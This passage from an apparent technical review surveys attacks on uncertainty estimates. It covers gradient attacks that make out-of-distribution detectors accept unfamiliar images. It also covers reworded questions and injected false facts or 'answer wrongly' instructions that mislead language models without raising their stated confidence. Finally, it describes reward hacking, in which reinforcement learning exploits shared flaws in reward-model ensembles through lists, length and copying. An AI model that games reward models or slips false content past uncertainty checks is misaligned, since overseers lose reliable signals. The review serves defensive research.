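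The evidential methods were among the worst on ImageNet, which supports the criticism that their uncertainty doesn't measure missing knowledge. Some versions do better. In the CIFAR-10 tests from *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), a modified evidential method had an AUROC of 96.6% on house numbers and 90.0% on CIFAR-100, while a deep ensemble had 96.3% and 90.7%. Both did worse on CIFAR-100, which is closer to the training data.

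### Different scores from the same networks

The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks as the deep ensemble but calculates uncertainty differently. For each class, it finds the range between the networks' lowest and highest probabilities. Its uncertainty estimate is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among all possible predictions within those ranges.

Suppose nine networks give class A a probability of 0.99 and the tenth gives it 0.60. The mutual information is only 0.078 nats, because nine of the ten agree. The credal score is 0.617, the difference between the entropies at 0.60 and at 0.99, and it would be the same if five networks gave 0.99 and five gave 0.60. This sensitivity to a single outlying network may explain why the wrapper detected unfamiliar images better.

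Other measures did worse than mutual information. Hofman and colleagues recalculated the ImageNet ensemble's epistemic uncertainty in two further ways:

| Measure | SSB-hard | NINCO | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 71.7% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| Variance of the class probabilities | 70.5% | 78.7% | 79.7% | 78.5% |
| Disagreement about the top label | 66.3% | 78.0% | 76.2% | 75.3% |

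The last measure is zero whenever all members favour the same label, which they do for most images, familiar or not. The choice of measure mattered even more for SNGP, whose AUROC on NINCO was 82% with mutual information and 53% with the variance. The result of comparing methods can therefore depend on the measure.

The near-OOD average in the table combines two very different results. Of the four sets, SSB-hard was the hardest for the ensemble and NINCO the easiest, although both count as near-OOD. NINCO was also easier than iNaturalist for all eight methods that Hofman and colleagues broke down by dataset. The standard division into near and far is therefore only a rough guide to how difficult a set will be.

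### Unfamiliar pictures inside ImageNet

Unfamiliar test images usually come from a different source than the training data, so a detector might partly be responding to differences in photographic style. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* by looking for unfamiliar objects within ImageNet's own validation set. They started with 2,597 images to which an earlier relabelling project had assigned no ImageNet class. Annotators compared each image with similar ImageNet classes and used reverse image search and descriptions from AI models. They kept 655 images that clearly showed something outside the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

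The team set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of the familiar images. With the best of 21 detectors, ResNet50 accepted 80% of the unfamiliar ones. Among networks trained on ImageNet labels, the lowest rate was 64%, from a frozen model with about seven billion weights and a newly trained last layer. Even counting models that match images with text, no combination of model and detector accepted less than 51%. A strong network, using the best detector for each set, wrongly accepted 3.8 times as large a share of these unfamiliar images as of those in NINCO.

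These pictures are unusually hard because each one had already fooled the people who built ImageNet. The detectors also didn't include deep ensembles or Bayesian networks. But the test shows that larger models still don't reliably detect unfamiliar objects that look much like familiar ones.

### Uncertainty along a path

Another approach is to move gradually away from familiar images and see whether uncertainty rises. The test in *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* takes two test images of different handwritten digits, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and blends them pixel by pixel:

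$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x_0 + \alpha\,x_1$$

A blend of a 0 and a 3 looks like neither digit, so it should lie off the data manifold. Researchers made ten blends for each pair of digits and averaged the results over all 45 pairs. In three kinds of Bayesian network, both epistemic and total uncertainty were low near the original images and peaked around the midpoint between them.

This is the desired behaviour, but the path also crosses the decision boundary. That crossing alone could produce the peak, as it does in the linear example, where neither model contains information about where the training data lie. Blending two images of the same digit would be a better test, because the path could leave the manifold without changing the correct label.

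The digits were also only 16 by 16 pixels, and a blend changes an image far more than an adversarial perturbation does. The experiment therefore gives little information about inputs just off the manifold.

### Detection with few false alarms

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would use. For example, a hospital that sends 30% of ordinary scans back for checking gains little from automation. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) measured how well detectors work when allowed to flag at most 1% of familiar images.

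Their score uses the area $A$ under the part of the curve where the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. A perfect detector has an area of 0.01 and a guessing one 0.00005. The standard rescaling is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{A-0.00005}{0.01-0.00005}\right)$$

so that guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection 1. Dividing $A$ by 0.01 gives the share of unfamiliar images caught, averaged over the permitted thresholds. The table shows this share for ensembles of five dropout networks, calculated from the published scores. Each network made ten predictions per image, and the detector used mutual information.

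| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Score | Average share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 0.62 | 24% |
| MNIST | Random noise | 0.53 | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.75 | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 1.00 | 100% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Adaptiope, a set of object pictures | 0.53 | 6% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Random noise | 0.67 | 34% |

The digit ensemble missed nearly all the noise images at these thresholds, even though the images look nothing like digits. The full curve looked much better because the ensemble could detect most of them once the false-alarm rate reached about 1%.

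A detector with a high AUROC can still have such failures. The ImageNet ensemble had an AUROC of about 78% on near-OOD images. If the uncertainty scores of familiar and unfamiliar images followed normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 78% would catch only 11% of the unfamiliar images at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Everett and colleagues also report scores close to 0.50 in most tests for what they call a deep ensemble. Its members trained with dropout on images altered by FGSM but predicted with dropout switched off, so these scores may not apply to an ordinary deep ensemble. Labelling errors become important when the limit on false alarms is as low as 1%. Rozumnyi and colleagues found 655 unfamiliar pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which is 1.3% of the set. A perfect detector would flag all of them and so appear to exceed the limit.

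### Strengthening the network's own guess

Zeng and colleagues attacked networks that would normally reject unfamiliar images. They assumed white-box access and used PGD to strengthen the network's own guess. At each of ten steps, they took the label $\hat y$ that was currently in the lead and changed the image to reduce the loss on that label:

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi\big(x' - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', \hat y))\big)$$

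where η is the step size. In one example, a DUE network trained on CIFAR-10 labelled a house number "airplane" with about 50% confidence. After the attack, its confidence was above 90%.

The networks rejected an image if no label reached a confidence of 90%. The table gives the share of house-number images that the CIFAR-10 networks rejected. An ε of 0.016 is about four steps on the usual scale of 256 pixel values.

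| Method | No attack | ε = 0.016 | ε = 0.031 | ε = 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 90% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| DUQ | 100% | 72% | 13% | 4% |
| DUE | 95% | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Deep ensemble, one step only | 53% | 39–43% | 59% | 76% |

SNGP went from rejecting nine in ten images to accepting nearly all of them. DUQ was more robust at the smallest attack budget but failed at the larger ones. DUE seems robust in this test. But on networks trained on MNIST and shown pictures of letters, an attack with ε at 0.1 reduced DUE's rejection rate from 69% to 1%, and DUQ's only from 98% to 78%. The results therefore don't support a general ranking of these methods.

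The ensemble's figures are not comparable with the others because Zeng and colleagues attacked it with a single step, to match the FGSM training that some of their ensembles had received. They give two slightly different results for the smallest budget. At the two larger budgets, the ensemble rejected more altered images than unaltered ones. The single large step probably overshot, since every change allowed at ε = 0.016 is also allowed at 0.063, and a well-optimised attack therefore can't do worse with the larger budget. Zeng and colleagues instead suggest that the best ε differs between datasets. In the many-step attacks by Ledda and colleagues, deep ensembles were the least robust method.

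The percentages don't isolate epistemic uncertainty, because the rejection rule uses confidence, which for DUQ requires rescaling its kernel scores into probabilities. Zeng and colleagues also don't report how many familiar images the same threshold rejects, so a network that rejects every image of a house number may also be rejecting many ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

Everett and colleagues used a weak attack to lower epistemic uncertainty directly, taking one step against the gradient of the mutual information, with ε no larger than 0.02. At false-alarm rates up to 1%, the ordinary dropout ensemble caught an average of about 50% of house numbers before the attack and 14% after it. For random noise, the average fell from 100% to about 20%.

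### Why unfamiliar images need smaller changes

Any confident answer to an unfamiliar image is a mistake, so the attacker need not cross the decision boundary and can simply raise the network's confidence in the label it already ranks highest. Zeng and colleagues add that aiming for the nearest label gives a shorter path than aiming for a chosen one.

In the linear example with two models and 1,000 input values, a familiar input starts with logits of 2.5 and 1.5 for the correct class. Suppose an unfamiliar input starts with logits of 1 and 0. Its average confidence is 62%, so a system with a 90% threshold rejects it. Changing every input value by 0.1 shifts both logits by 2.

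| Starting input | Change needed for 90% confidence in a wrong answer | Crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, correctly labelled | 0.215 | Yes |
| Unfamiliar | 0.09 | No |

The attack on the unfamiliar input needs less than half the change, and the network's uncertainty about that input falls from the first step. The attack therefore avoids the problem with the joint objective, where a heavy weight on uncertainty can push a familiar input back towards its correct label.

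Familiar images are also vulnerable when the attack budget is large enough. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) used low confidence to detect images attacked by PGD with a budget of 4/255, and got an AUROC of only 10.5% across 14 image models.

### Later attacks on detectors

More recent work has found the same weakness in other detectors. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, describe current detectors as highly susceptible to attack. An attacker can raise an unfamiliar image's score until the detector accepts it, as Zeng and colleagues did, or lower a familiar image's score until the detector rejects it. Some detectors slightly alter each image before scoring it, and Stoica and colleagues found that this tends to protect against one of these attacks but not the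 other.

*RODEO* (2025) includes tests on near-OOD images, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one. The table shows the AUROC before and after a long PGD attack.

| Detector | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PLP | 98.4% | 0.1% |
| ALOE | 97.8% | 5.0% |
| ATOM | 82.7% | 24.4% |

The attack reversed PLP's ranking almost completely. ALOE and ATOM failed even though both train on adversarial examples, while two newer robust detectors in the same comparison kept about 69%. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal with approximate Bayesian networks.

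These results add credibility to the failures that Zeng and colleagues found, but they come from different detectors. A direct repeat would attack SNGP, DUQ, DUE and a deep ensemble with the same number of steps and set every threshold to accept the same share of familiar images. It should also include near-OOD images, since Zeng and colleagues used only letters and house numbers, which look very different from the training data. Near-OOD images often have lower uncertainty before the attack, so an attacker would probably need to change them even less.

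## Do the same failures appear in language models and reward models?

Language models and reward models fail in similar ways. A language model can switch from a correct answer to a wrong one while its estimated uncertainty hardly changes. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, can all overrate the same bad answer, so an ensemble of them shows little disagreement. The evidence is thinner than for image classifiers, and most of it comes from small or outdated models.

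### Three measures of a language model's uncertainty

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer, such as "B, 80%". *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) calls this number verbal confidence. In one version, the model reasons step by step before giving the number. In another, it answers several times, and the final confidence is the average of the percentages. The method works with any chatbot because it needs only the text of the reply.

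A second method uses the probabilities behind the text. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or fragment) in its vocabulary. Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Falsehoods*, take the ten most probable tokens at each of the $T$ positions in an answer and average the entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_{t,i}\,\ln p_{t,i}$$

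They also compute the *perplexity*, which uses only the probability $p_t$ of each token that the model actually wrote:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

An answer with two tokens of probability 0.9 and 0.5 has a perplexity of 1.49, while complete certainty gives 1. Both scores depend on wording as well as content, because the model divides probability between answers that mean the same thing, such as "Rome" and "The capital is Rome". Fastowski and colleagues reduced this effect by telling the models to answer in one to three words.

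The third method samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they agree. If seven out of ten answers name Barbara McClintock and three name Marie Curie, the agreement is 70%, and the entropy over the two names is 0.61 nats. Differences in wording matter less with this method, but sampling ten answers takes about ten times the computation of sampling one.

All three methods use a single set of weights, so none compares different plausible models. They can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A model that has learned a popular falsehood may repeat it confidently in every sample.

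### The edge of the data in text

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible sequences of 20 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Meaningful text therefore fills a tiny part of the space of possible sequences, as photographs do in the space of possible images. But text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by 1/255. The smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a character or token, and its effect varies widely. Replacing "big" with "large" usually preserves a sentence's meaning, while adding "not" can reverse it.

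Obadinma and Zhu therefore replace the perturbation budget with a limit on similarity. For a question $x$, their attack looks for a new wording $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; C(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') > \tau$$

where $C$ is the stated confidence, Sim measures how similar the two texts are and τ is the threshold.

The sentence "Marie Curie was awarded the Nobel Prize in Physiology" is false but ordinary English. It isn't "off the manifold" in the way a question full of typos is, so there is no reason to expect a score that measures distance from the training text to flag it.

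### Stated confidence under adversarial wording

Obadinma and Zhu attacked Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from each of three sets, covering medicine, common misconceptions and general reasoning. One attack removes each word in turn to measure how much the stated confidence changes, then replaces the words that changed it most with synonyms. Another, which they also ran on two larger models, tries random replacements, swaps and deletions.

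| Attack on the question | Average fall in confidence | Questions with a fall | Correct answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, two smaller models | 5.8 points | 29.3% | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Random edits, two smaller models | 7.6 points | 42.5% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Random edits, Llama-3-70B | 4.7 points | 32.5% | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| Random edits, GPT-4o | 4.8 points | 37.9% | 13.3% | 32.5% |

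Another attack, which appends a fixed string of words to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every question), changed answers far more readily than it lowered confidence. A genetic algorithm builds the string from words related to uncertainty by repeatedly recombining the most effective candidates. On Llama-3-8B, the optimised string lowered confidence by 10.3 points on average and by 29.5 in the worst case, while a random string of such words lowered it by only 0.3. But the random string changed 45% of the correct answers, compared with 56% for the optimised one, so many of the changes probably reflect a general sensitivity to added text.

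When Obadinma and Zhu used existing attacks that target only the answer, accuracy fell but stated confidence dropped by at most 5%. They also deleted words from the questions one at a time, starting with the most important. Even with most of a question gone, average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level, although the answers changed more and more often. This resembles an image classifier confidently labelling a kind of object absent from its training data.

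All of these attacks aimed to lower confidence, so they don't directly test whether an attacker can produce a wrong and confident answer. Obadinma and Zhu note that there is less room to raise confidence, because the models rarely state low confidence. But an attacker might not need to raise it. In one test on common misconceptions, random edits changed every answer that Llama-3-8B had originally got right, and its average confidence over all questions only fell from 88% to 77%. This average somewhat understates the drop on the changed answers, since the largest falls tended to occur there.

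Adding phrases that explicitly asked the model to be more or less confident had a much larger effect. The stated percentages shifted strongly, so anyone who can insert an instruction may be able to influence them directly. In experiments on models that answer questions about pictures, Khanmohammadi and colleagues did raise confidence in wrong answers, but they did so by altering the picture.

### False statements inserted into prompts

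Fastowski and colleagues studied an attacker who adds text to a user's question before it reaches the model, for example through a malicious browser extension. They took 1,000 questions from each of three trivia sets and, for each of seven models, kept only the questions that the model normally answered correctly. On average, the models answered wrongly 55% of the time when the attacker appended an instruction to give a wrong answer, 43% when the attacker put a false fact before the question, such as the wrong name for a prizewinner, and 26% when the attacker put an unrelated fact there.

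The table shows the average token entropy on one of the sets, TriviaQA, with the remaining accuracy in brackets.

| Model | No attack | Instruction to be wrong | False fact | Unrelated fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.88 (64.9%) | 0.12 (93.4%) | 0.15 (94.0%) |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.19 | 0.51 (27.5%) | 0.22 (36.4%) | 0.25 (70.5%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.21 | 0.60 (56.8%) | 0.19 (30.8%) | 0.28 (76.4%) |

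The instruction raised the entropy of every model, probably because a trivia question has one right answer but many wrong ones. If a model is equally likely to choose any of ten wrong names, the entropy of that choice is 2.3 nats, no matter how reliably the model can give the right one. The rise would then reflect the number of wrong answers the instruction allows, not uncertainty about the right answer.

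A false fact supplies one particular wrong name, so the probability is less likely to spread across many answers. Phi-3.5-mini got about seven in ten of these questions wrong and was slightly less uncertain than before the attack. On HotpotQA, another of the sets, its accuracy was 31% and its entropy fell from 0.35 to 0.26. The attacker did not use gradients or try to reduce the uncertainty. A milder instruction, which asked for an alternative answer, had a similar effect on LLaMA-2-13B. Its accuracy on TriviaQA was 57%, and its entropy fell from 0.19 to 0.11.

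Overall, Fastowski and colleagues found higher uncertainty after successful attacks and used it to build detectors. For each model, they trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the entropy, perplexity and average token probability. Detectors trained for one known attack had an average AUROC of 95% for the instruction attack, 87% for the false-fact attack and 89% for the unrelated-fact attack. A detector for all three attacks reached only 59%.

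That last figure is surprising, because running the three specialised detectors and taking the highest score should probably do better. The unattacked examples included only correct answers, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise wrong answers, as Fastowski and colleagues acknowledge. Each score averages ten generated answers, so running the detector on every question takes a lot of compute.

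### Why the two studies point in different directions

Stated confidence looks like a poor warning sign in the first study, while token uncertainty looks like a useful one in the second. One reason is that a stated percentage is more text the model has learned to write, whereas token entropy is calculated from the probabilities the model uses to choose its answer. The models nearly always wrote high percentages. Obadinma and Zhu found that their attacks weakened the match between stated confidence and token probabilities.

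The attacks also differed in whether they changed the task, as an instruction to be wrong does but a reworded question or false facts do not. With false facts, the two studies largely agree that many answers change and uncertainty moves little. Attacks on the labels of CLIP, the model that matches images with text, often even lowered its uncertainty. Neither study of language models measured stated confidence, token entropy and agreement all under the same attack, or let an attacker search for wrong answers with low entropy.

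### Reward models as a target

A reward model takes a question $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a score $r(x,y)$. Engineers train it on pairs of answers for which people have marked the better one, usually with the formula

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big)}$$

They can use the scores in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score higher on average.

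Optimising answers against a reward model is a search for inputs to which a fixed network gives a high output, as is a gradient attack. Nobody intends to fool the reward model, but the search can favour an answer either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) call this a "semi-adversarial dynamic" in *Helping or Herding?*. The resulting failure is *over-optimisation*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

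### Scores from several reward models

If the errors of separately trained reward models differ, an answer that exploits one of them should get lower scores from the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$:

$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \text{worst-case: } \min_i r_i, \qquad \text{variance-penalised: } \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

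Three invented answers show how they behave, with λ at 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst-case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.5, 2, 2, 2, 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.4 | 1.0 | −1.52 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 4.5, 4, 4, 4, 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.95 |

Mean scoring ranks both bad answers above the good one. The other two rules rank the answer that only one model overrates below the good one, but all three rank the answer that every model overrates above it. The variance-penalised formula has the same form as an attacker's joint objective, which is to maximise the loss minus λ times the uncertainty. A search that uses this formula therefore tends to select exploits on which the reward models agree.

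Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion weights, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained ensembles of five much smaller models on its preferences. In some tests they flipped 25% of the preference labels, because people often disagree about which answer is better. They then optimised a language model with 1.4 billion weights against the ensembles and checked the result with the gold model.

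In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per question, ensembles of reward models raised the final gold score by about 30% over single reward models with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Worst-case and variance-penalised scoring showed no over-optimisation, but mean scoring did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, worst-case and variance-penalised scoring reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it on their own.

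Disagreement between the reward models was a useful signal in this experiment. With noisy labels, the variance between them grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when training used their mean score, but by only about 20% when it used the variance penalty. But the gold model also defined what counted as good. If it shared a weakness with the small models, such as a bias toward long answers, exploiting that weakness would have looked like an improvement.

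### Five exploits that ensembles reward

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models for three tasks. They used human preferences for helpful conversation and summaries of online posts, and labels for whether one text supports another for factual summaries of news articles. To build two kinds of ensemble, they trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one into five reward models. A *pretrain ensemble* combines reward models fine-tuned from different language models, and a *finetune ensemble* combines the five fine-tuned from the same one.

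All 25 reward models for a task had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged on the answers that optimisation produced. When choosing the best of 16 answers for the first two tasks, two reward models built from different pretrained models picked different answers more than half the time. Combining these more diverse models in an ensemble improved the results. For summaries of online posts, a larger reward model rated the best-of-n answer above the original model's answer 90% of the time with a pretrain ensemble, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 85.3% with a single reward model. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data and may share some of the errors.

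After reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues found five exploits that even pretrain ensembles did not prevent:

- In conversation, about half of the answers took the form of a list, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries of online posts became twice as long.
- These summaries also copied more from the post. The longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, doubled in length.
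- Factual summaries became much shorter.
- Factual summaries contained fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

The ensemble members gave these features high scores, so their disagreement did not reveal the problem. As with image classifiers, members trained on the same data tend to rely on the same patterns. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

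This result is less favourable than that of Coste and colleagues, whose ensembles did well even though their members all shared one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences, which may explain part of the difference. They also trained each language model roughly to convergence and looked at the answers themselves, which revealed changes that a single quality score can hide.

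### The part of the error that disagreement misses

A 2026 analysis turns this into a formula. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) treat each evaluator's score as the true quality plus an error. Suppose $J$ evaluators have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ. If they have no other systematic differences, then

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

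where disagreement is the variance between the evaluators' scores for one answer. The two quantities always add up to σ². With four evaluators and σ² at 1:

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

As the evaluators' errors become more alike, the ensemble gets less accurate but appears more certain. Afrin and Shihab also show that the shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. If every evaluator overrates an answer by three points, the scores are the same as for an answer that really is three points better. Only outside evidence, such as a check against a known solution, can distinguish the two cases.

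In their tests with real evaluators, four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, as in the middle row. At that correlation, any number of evaluators would be equivalent to no more than 1.8 independent ones.

They also limit how much a search can exploit the errors. If the average error has variance $v$ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the highest-scoring of $K$ answers is overrated by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, apart from any constant error for the question. For 32 answers, the limit is 2.6 with a single evaluator whose error variance is 1. Averaging more evaluators to reduce $v$ to 0.67 lowers the limit to 2.1, but searching 12,500 answers raises it to 3.5.

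On 120 school mathematics problems with 32 candidate answers each, five evaluators together selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators did. Worst-case and variance-penalised scoring each selected a correct answer on 10.8% of the problems and the plain mean on 10.0%, a difference of one problem. This doesn't refute the advantage that Coste and colleagues found for cautious scoring, because their search was far larger and the small language model in this test produced correct answers only 3% of the time, which left few for any rule to select.

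### Limits on the search without a perturbation budget

An attacker who alters a photograph has to stay within ε of the original. When a language model is trained against a reward model, there is no original answer to stay close to, so the search for higher reward can move towards any text the language model can produce. Engineers usually discourage large changes by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the trained model's distribution of answers and the initial model's. A large enough gain in reward can outweigh this penalty. In best-of-n sampling, the number of answers sampled limits the search instead.

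Exploits found by training also differ from pixel perturbations, which each fit one image and resemble faint noise. Reinforcement learning changes weights that the language model uses for every question, so it favours habits that raise the score on many questions, such as writing lists. People can notice such habits in a sample of answers. An attacker looks for errors, but training reinforces anything that raises the score, including better answers, so part of the rise is usually real improvement.

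The KL penalty and an ensemble work better together. Coste and colleagues prevented over-optimisation with a KL penalty weight of only 0.01 when they used the ensemble's worst-case or variance-penalised score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the quality of the final answers.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that keeping a language model closer to its initial state in an earlier stage of training made later optimisation against reward models less safe. They first trained a model with 14 billion weights directly on preference pairs, using three strengths of a setting that holds it close to its starting point. They then optimised each version against an ensemble of three reward models and tracked its accuracy on school mathematics. As the setting got stronger, their measure of damage, which adds up the periods when the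 reward score had grown more than the accuracy, rose from 31 to 43 to 146, and average disagreement between the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09.

This is weak evidence. Three results would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The gap between reward and accuracy was negative for most of the training, so by this measure accuracy had grown more than reward. In the least conservative version the gap fell to about minus three million, probably because the formula divides by the initial accuracy, which may have been zero. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes answers less varied and so easier to exploit, but the entropy before the second stage was almost the same in all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82. Comparing plain accuracy across several runs per setting would give a clearer answer.

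## Which defences keep uncertainty high, and what do they guarantee?

Engineers design most uncertainty estimators without an attacker in mind. To protect the estimates, they can train the network on attacked inputs, prove an upper limit on its confidence, add random noise at test time, or output a set of possible labels instead of one. Proven limits and label sets come with a mathematical guarantee for input changes up to a fixed size. The evidence for training on attacked inputs and adding noise comes only from the attacks that researchers have tried.

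### Training on the most confident noise

Along with their theorem about ReLU networks, Hein and colleagues proposed a way to lower confidence on unfamiliar images within the normal pixel range. Adversarial confidence enhanced training, or ACET, mixes smoothed random noise into the training images. Around each noise image $z$, PGD searches for the image $u$ with the most confident label, and training then lowers that confidence. The full loss is

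$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(y_i, x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \max_k\, \ln p_k(u)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the usual loss on the correct label and $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1 and ε to 0.3. They compared ACET with ordinary training and with a simpler version that uses noise but no search. The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of image from unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs by confidence.

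| Images to detect | Ordinary | Noise, no search | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise, attacked | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| House numbers | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10, attacked | 3.4% | 1.4% | 51.2% |

Without ACET's search, the network became unsure about noise but stayed confident about slightly altered noise. ACET made it unsure about both. ACET made no difference on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set, probably because photographs of unfamiliar objects look nothing like noise. On attacked CIFAR-10 photographs, it raised the AUROC from nearly zero to chance level.

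ACET did not reduce accuracy, but each training step includes a 40-step search. The trained network is still a ReLU network, so its confidence approaches 1 far from the data. Noise images had to be multiplied by a median factor of 45 to reach 99.9% confidence, compared with 8 for the ordinary network.

Later methods used photographs instead of noise. ATOM, for example, selects the outlier photographs that are hardest to detect and trains on altered versions of them. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) trained ACET and ATOM on a large collection of photographs and attacked the unfamiliar test images with a budget of 0.01, about 2.5/255. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the attack lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 86% to 4% for ACET and from 78% to 22% for ATOM.

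ATOM's developers had reported nearly perfect detection at an attack budget of 8/255, but their CIFAR-10 model had an AUROC of only 14% under the new attack, which used a smaller budget. An existing ACET model kept an AUROC of 81%, though its accuracy was 91.5% instead of the usual 95%. The AUROC of a CIFAR-100 model from the same source dropped to 0.2%.

One network detected unfamiliar images surprisingly well without having trained on any. It had been trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images solely to make its labels robust. Attacks lowered its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images from 83% to 75%. However, its accuracy on clean images was just 87%.

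### Altering familiar images as well

ACET and ATOM alter only the unfamiliar images during training, but an attacker can also alter a familiar image so that the detector rejects it. ATD trains on altered images of both kinds, but it needs a separate collection of outliers. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) avoids the outliers by training only on attacked versions of familiar images. The network learns to place images of the same class close together in feature space. An image's uncertainty is the distance from its features to those of one of its nearest training images.

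Training on attacked images can make the loss change sharply with small changes to the weights, which makes good weights harder to find. Before each update, the sharpness-aware method therefore moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss most. It computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights for which the loss stays low when they change slightly, but requires an extra gradient calculation at every step.

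The table gives the AUROC averaged over six unfamiliar datasets. The attacks changed both familiar and unfamiliar test images by up to 8/255.

| Familiar images and method | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ATOM | 88.2% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ATD | 94.2% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware | 95.8% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ATOM | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ATD | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-100, sharpness-aware | 87.3% | 88.1% |

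Most of the improvement came from training on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, this training raised the AUROC, averaged over clean images and five attacks, from 79.5% to 94.5%. Adding the sharpness-aware updates raised it only to 94.8%, but also reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted at a fixed threshold from 32% to 28%. The choice of training attack mattered a great deal, as the average AUROC dropped to 71.7% when Li and colleagues replaced their attack, Jitter, with PGD.

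These scores probably overstate the robustness. The test attacks came from a standard software library and target the classifier's label, and Li and colleagues describe no attack on the distance that serves as the uncertainty score. They call two of their attacks adaptive, but one only adjusts its own step size and the other is the standard AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the detector did slightly better under PGD than without it. An undefended detector based on entropy kept an AUROC of 48% on CIFAR-10, but when Stoica and colleagues attacked the similar softmax score directly, with the same budget, its AUROC fell to 4%.

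### Training the epistemic uncertainty itself

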